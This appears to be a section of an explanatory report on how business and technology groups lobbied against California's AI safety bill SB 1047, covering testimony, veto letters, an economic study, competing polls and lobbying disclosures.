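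The shared arguments don't prove that the coalition influenced Newsom. Its letters had been reaching his office since March, so influence is possible, but he was hearing from many other opponents too. Eight members of Congress from California, for example, wrote to him on 15 August to ask for a veto. The coalition's veto request also quotes a warning Newsom had given at a Berkeley symposium earlier that year against over-regulating and chasing "a shiny object", so he was already worried about excessive regulation before he received the request. Their figures for one statistic also differ slightly. The coalition wrote that California was home to 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Newsom wrote 32.

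## How the opposing groups divided the lobbying

No published source documents an agreement among SB 1047's opponents about who would do what. Hearing transcripts, letters and news reports show who spoke, who wrote and who paid for research, so any division of the work has to be inferred from those records. The groups clearly cooperated at times, and one seems to have reused another's text. But they also duplicated much of each other's work, as they might have if each was just acting for its own members.

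### Who testified

The Senate Judiciary Committee allowed each side two main witnesses, who had two minutes each. Other opponents could give only their name, organisation and position, so somebody had to decide who the two main witnesses would be. Lobbyists don't always settle this beforehand. When several opponents of a medical debt bill came forward at once on 2 April, Senator Scott Wilk had to ask whether they agreed on their second witness, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

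The two main witnesses against SB 1047 that day were Ronak Daylami of CalChamber and Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress (the transcript has "Meyers"). TechNet and CCIA only registered their opposition. Daylami and Miers both objected to making developers responsible for other people's misuse of a model. Daylami otherwise concentrated on vague requirements and the need for national consistency, while Miers argued that the bill would protect established companies from new competitors.

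Three weeks later, the only main opposition witness was CalChamber's Ben Golombek, who was standing in for a colleague and repeated much of Daylami's statement almost word for word. TechNet's Dylan Hoffman then said, "Align our comments with the Chamber" (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*, 2024). This is the most explicit sign of coordination in the hearing transcripts, though it may mean only that TechNet agreed with Golombek's testimony. Wilk, who had abstained in the Judiciary Committee, said he would now vote for the bill.

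In June, Daylami testified before the Assembly privacy committee, where she used to work, but the committee passed SB 1047 anyway. According to CalChamber's biography of her, she advised the committee's chairman during the negotiations over the California Consumer Privacy Act while working there. That experience may help explain why CalChamber took the lead on SB 1047, but it isn't evidence of special influence.

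The opposition's other main witness represented small business and ran a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) doesn't name the witness. The witness said that "in all honesty" the bill would not cover the company's current model, but feared that rules for large developers would indirectly hurt the small firms that build on their work. Asked later about the consequences of slower development, the witness added that the company might one day spend $100 million on training.

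Several other organisations registered opposition that day. One lobbyist, Stephanie Morwell, spoke for both the Consumer Technology Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, so two names on a committee's list can represent one person's work.

CalChamber did not lead on every AI bill. On 2 July the Assembly Judiciary Committee heard SB 942, a bill about disclosing AI-generated content. CalChamber's representative said only that it opposed the bill, while CCIA's endorsed TechNet's comments, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). A month earlier, CCIA (2024) had submitted a joint letter supporting SB 893, another AI bill, on behalf of CalChamber, TechNet and three other groups. Two of those three, Engine and the R Street Institute, later signed a separate request to veto SB 1047 instead of CalChamber's. The associations seem to have divided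 the lead role bill by bill, but the letters don't show how they decided who would lead.

### Letters outside CalChamber's coalition

In its letter of 11 March, Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers by treating new models less favourably than "derivative" models built on existing ones. It praised CalCompute but thought the bill's problems outweighed that benefit.

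In August it joined seven other groups in asking Newsom for a veto. The copy that NetChoice (2024) published lists the signers alphabetically:

- Bay Area Council, an association of large employers
- Chamber of Progress
- Context Fund, which had published its own analysis of the bill
- Engine, which represents start-ups
- NetChoice, an internet trade association
- R Street Institute, a free-market think tank
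- Silicon Valley Leadership Group
- TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank

The letter doesn't identify a lead organisation, but Chamber of Progress probably organised it. The group announced the letter on 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill, and put its own name first. The signers said they came from "across the ideological spectrum", a claim CalChamber's coalition of business associations could not have made as easily. They called the bill's critical harms "theoretical" and complained that amendments had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study.

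Chamber of Progress says that its corporate partners cannot vote on or veto its positions, so its opposition is weak evidence of what any particular partner wanted. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both this letter and CalChamber's, which shows that the two campaigns were compatible but not that they had a common plan.

NVCA (2024), the venture capital association, sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter on 6 August that is better evidence of shared drafting. CalChamber had argued in the spring that the bill regulated AI technology instead of high-risk applications, and so created regulatory uncertainty, compliance costs and liability risks. NVCA made the same points in the same order, and both then warned that restricting California businesses could leave people "more vulnerable" to models from elsewhere.

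NVCA also called the bill the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act", a title that had changed by May, and attacked a test for hazardous capabilities that was no longer in the text. NVCA probably worked from CalChamber's March letter or from talking points based on it.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a national organisation separate from CalChamber, asked Newsom for a veto on 22 August, before the Assembly voted. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) focuses on small businesses that use open-source models. On 30 August, SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association added a national security argument, warning that the bill would direct users to less safe foreign models. CalChamber made its own veto request on 6 September.

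Newsom received at least four veto requests from business and technology groups in little more than two weeks. Each had its own emphasis, but all four argued that developers could not meet the bill's requirements and that it would damage innovation. This overlap suggests that the groups had not planned a strict division of labour. Repetition can still help in lobbying, since a governor may pay more attention to an objection that several groups raise.

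The groups also cited the same politicians. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August and organised the letter from eight California members of Congress a week later. CalChamber publicised her first letter, the US Chamber cited it, and the Chamber of Progress group and SIIA referred to the second. The American Prospect reported that the congressional letter echoed arguments and language from the industry's letters.

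Technology companies sent separate letters and wrote more about their own businesses. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener in June that the bill would discourage the release of open-source models like Llama. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, Local News Matters reported. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter.

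The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders went further than the companies, claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that this kind of claim was false, because the perjury provision applied only to intentional lies.

Investors also lobbied through people close to Governor Newsom. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom's, to press for a veto. Y Combinator hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom in its first formal lobbying campaign in California. Private lobbying of this kind may have mattered more than the letters, but it leaves much less of a record.

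### The Encina study

CalChamber's research foundation, the California Foundation for Commerce and Education, published a short economic study of the bill by the consultancy Encina Advisors. The study, *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, dated 12 August 2024, concludes that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state". CalChamber promoted the study nine days later.

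The study describes the size of California's AI industry and lists reasons why the bill might create uncertainty. Two of those reasons come from an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's most active opponents. The firm asked, for instance, whether researchers' salaries would count towards the $100 million threshold, but the final bill counted only computing power. The study doesn't model how companies would respond to the bill. It doesn't estimate how many would leave or what compliance would cost them, and it doesn't compare that cost with the cost of moving.

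At the June hearing, Daylami had also warned that companies might develop AI in neighbouring states instead. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models. If he was right, a company could not avoid the bill by moving its laboratory to Texas. The study doesn't discuss this problem.

To show what California might lose, Encina used figures for an official industry category that covers natural-science and engineering research but leaves out biotechnology and nanotechnology. The category had 111,259 workers in California in 2023, who earned $24 billion and paid an estimated $1.86 billion in state income tax. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to it, according to the study, but so do many laboratories unrelated to AI.

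The $1.86 billion is therefore the tax paid by a whole research workforce, not an estimate of the bill's cost. If a tenth of those workers left the state, California would lose about $186 million a year, but the study gives no reason to expect that any particular share would leave.

It also contains an arithmetical error. Encina says that California's capital gains tax revenue rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase". The correct figure is about 132%, so someone probably dropped the first digit. The mistake weakens Encina's own case, which suggests carelessness rather than bias, but it appears twice in a six-page document.

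Encina's count of leading AI companies in California, 32 of the top 50, matches the one in Newsom's veto message. Newsom's staff may have read the study, but the number comes from a Forbes list that anyone could have used.

### The polls

CalChamber also publicised a poll in late August, shortly before the final votes. The pollster's memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), does not name a client. The American Prospect identified the poll as CalChamber's, and a CalChamber representative, Denise Davis, answered the magazine's questions about it.

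The firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely California voters online from 9 to 12 August. Before asking about SB 1047, it told them that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. The state had only about 18 million jobs at the time. In the next question, the firm described the bill as creating an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". It said small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". It also said some people expected companies to leave.

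After reading this, 46 per cent opposed the bill, 28 per cent supported it and 26 per cent were neutral. The question contained no argument in favour and didn't mention safety, cyberattacks, weapons or the $100 million threshold. Davis said the wording came directly from the bill and pointed to its financial penalties. Those penalties could have reached tens of millions of dollars, but only for developers of covered models. The new agency was still in the bill during the interviews but had been removed by the time CalChamber promoted the results.

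Wiener said the poll used the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. A push poll contacts large numbers of voters to spread a message under the guise of a survey. This one had about 1,000 respondents, so it looks more like an ordinary opinion poll with a badly slanted question. When given the opposition's description of the bill, more respondents opposed it than supported it, though opponents were not a majority. The result is weak evidence of what voters would have thought of the bill itself.

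Supporters commissioned polls too. A poll for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm found 77 per cent support in May. In July, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, found 59 per cent support with a question that included an argument from each side (AIPI, 2024). In September, Economic Security Project Action announced that 80 per cent of registered voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill (*New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047*, 2024). However, that survey covered the whole country, and the results in YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) have no undecided group.

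AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions for the most useful poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who, unlike Colson, opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full wording of the main question, which listed the bill's requirements, then opponents' fear that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power, and then supporters' concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

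| Interviews (2024) | Sponsor | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | California voters | 77% | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| 9–12 August | CalChamber | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |
| September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered US voters | 80% | 20% |

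Support in the joint poll fell to 54 per cent when voters heard more of each side's arguments, and to 48 per cent when they also heard which public figures were on each side. Opposition rose to 33 per cent. Opinions evidently changed easily, as expected for a technical bill that few people had followed, but supporters outnumbered opponents in every version.

The two polls also differed on who should regulate AI. In CalChamber's poll, 51 per cent preferred federal regulation and 25 per cent preferred state regulation. In the joint poll, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34 per cent wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. These results are compatible, since many voters may have preferred a federal law but wanted a state law if there wasn't one.

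### What lobbying filings can show

California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State. The reports list the bills an organisation lobbied on and the total it spent, including payments to outside lobbying firms. They don't divide the total among the bills, so it is only an upper limit on what the organisation spent on any one of them. An association that spent $500,000 in a quarter and listed 50 bills might have spent most of that money on SB 1047 or hardly any of it.

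The reports for July to September 2024 cover the Assembly votes and the veto campaign, but also the end of the legislative session, when organisations lobby on many other bills. Adding up the totals for everyone who listed SB 1047 would therefore greatly exaggerate the cost of the campaign against it. It could also count the same money twice, once when a company paid an association and again when the association spent it.

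The totals can be misleading. Google paid CCIA $7 million in summer 2024, while both were opposing SB 1047, but the money concerned other bills.

Campaign contributions are even harder to connect to one bill. The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren and two other Silicon Valley representatives, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received $4.2 million over their careers in Congress from AI companies, AI investors and software companies in groups that opposed the bill. The total included donations from the companies' employees. It reflects a long relationship with the industry, but doesn't show that anyone paid for the letter to Newsom.

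### SB 53 and later AI bills

The opponents' positions diverged in 2025, when Wiener proposed a narrower bill, SB 53. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. It had no shutdown requirement or duties for cloud companies. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA took an "oppose unless amended" position, while Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047.

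CalChamber's position was more flexible than the one it had taken on SB 1047, and was consistent with its 2024 veto request, which said it could support some form of state action. Because the groups had all opposed SB 1047, it had been hard to see that they differed over how much regulation they could accept.

CalChamber has also opposed bills about how businesses use AI. In April 2025, CalChamber (2025) led a coalition letter against AB 1018, which would have regulated automated decision systems, and labelled the bill a "cost driver". This is in tension with the coalition's 2024 argument that California should regulate the uses of AI and not its development. CalChamber answered that AB 1018 went beyond high-risk uses and covered businesses of every size. It later added five more AI bills to its Affordability Agenda, an annual list of proposals it considers costly, because they would "overregulate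 and possibly ban" AI tools that it describes as cost-effective and beneficial.
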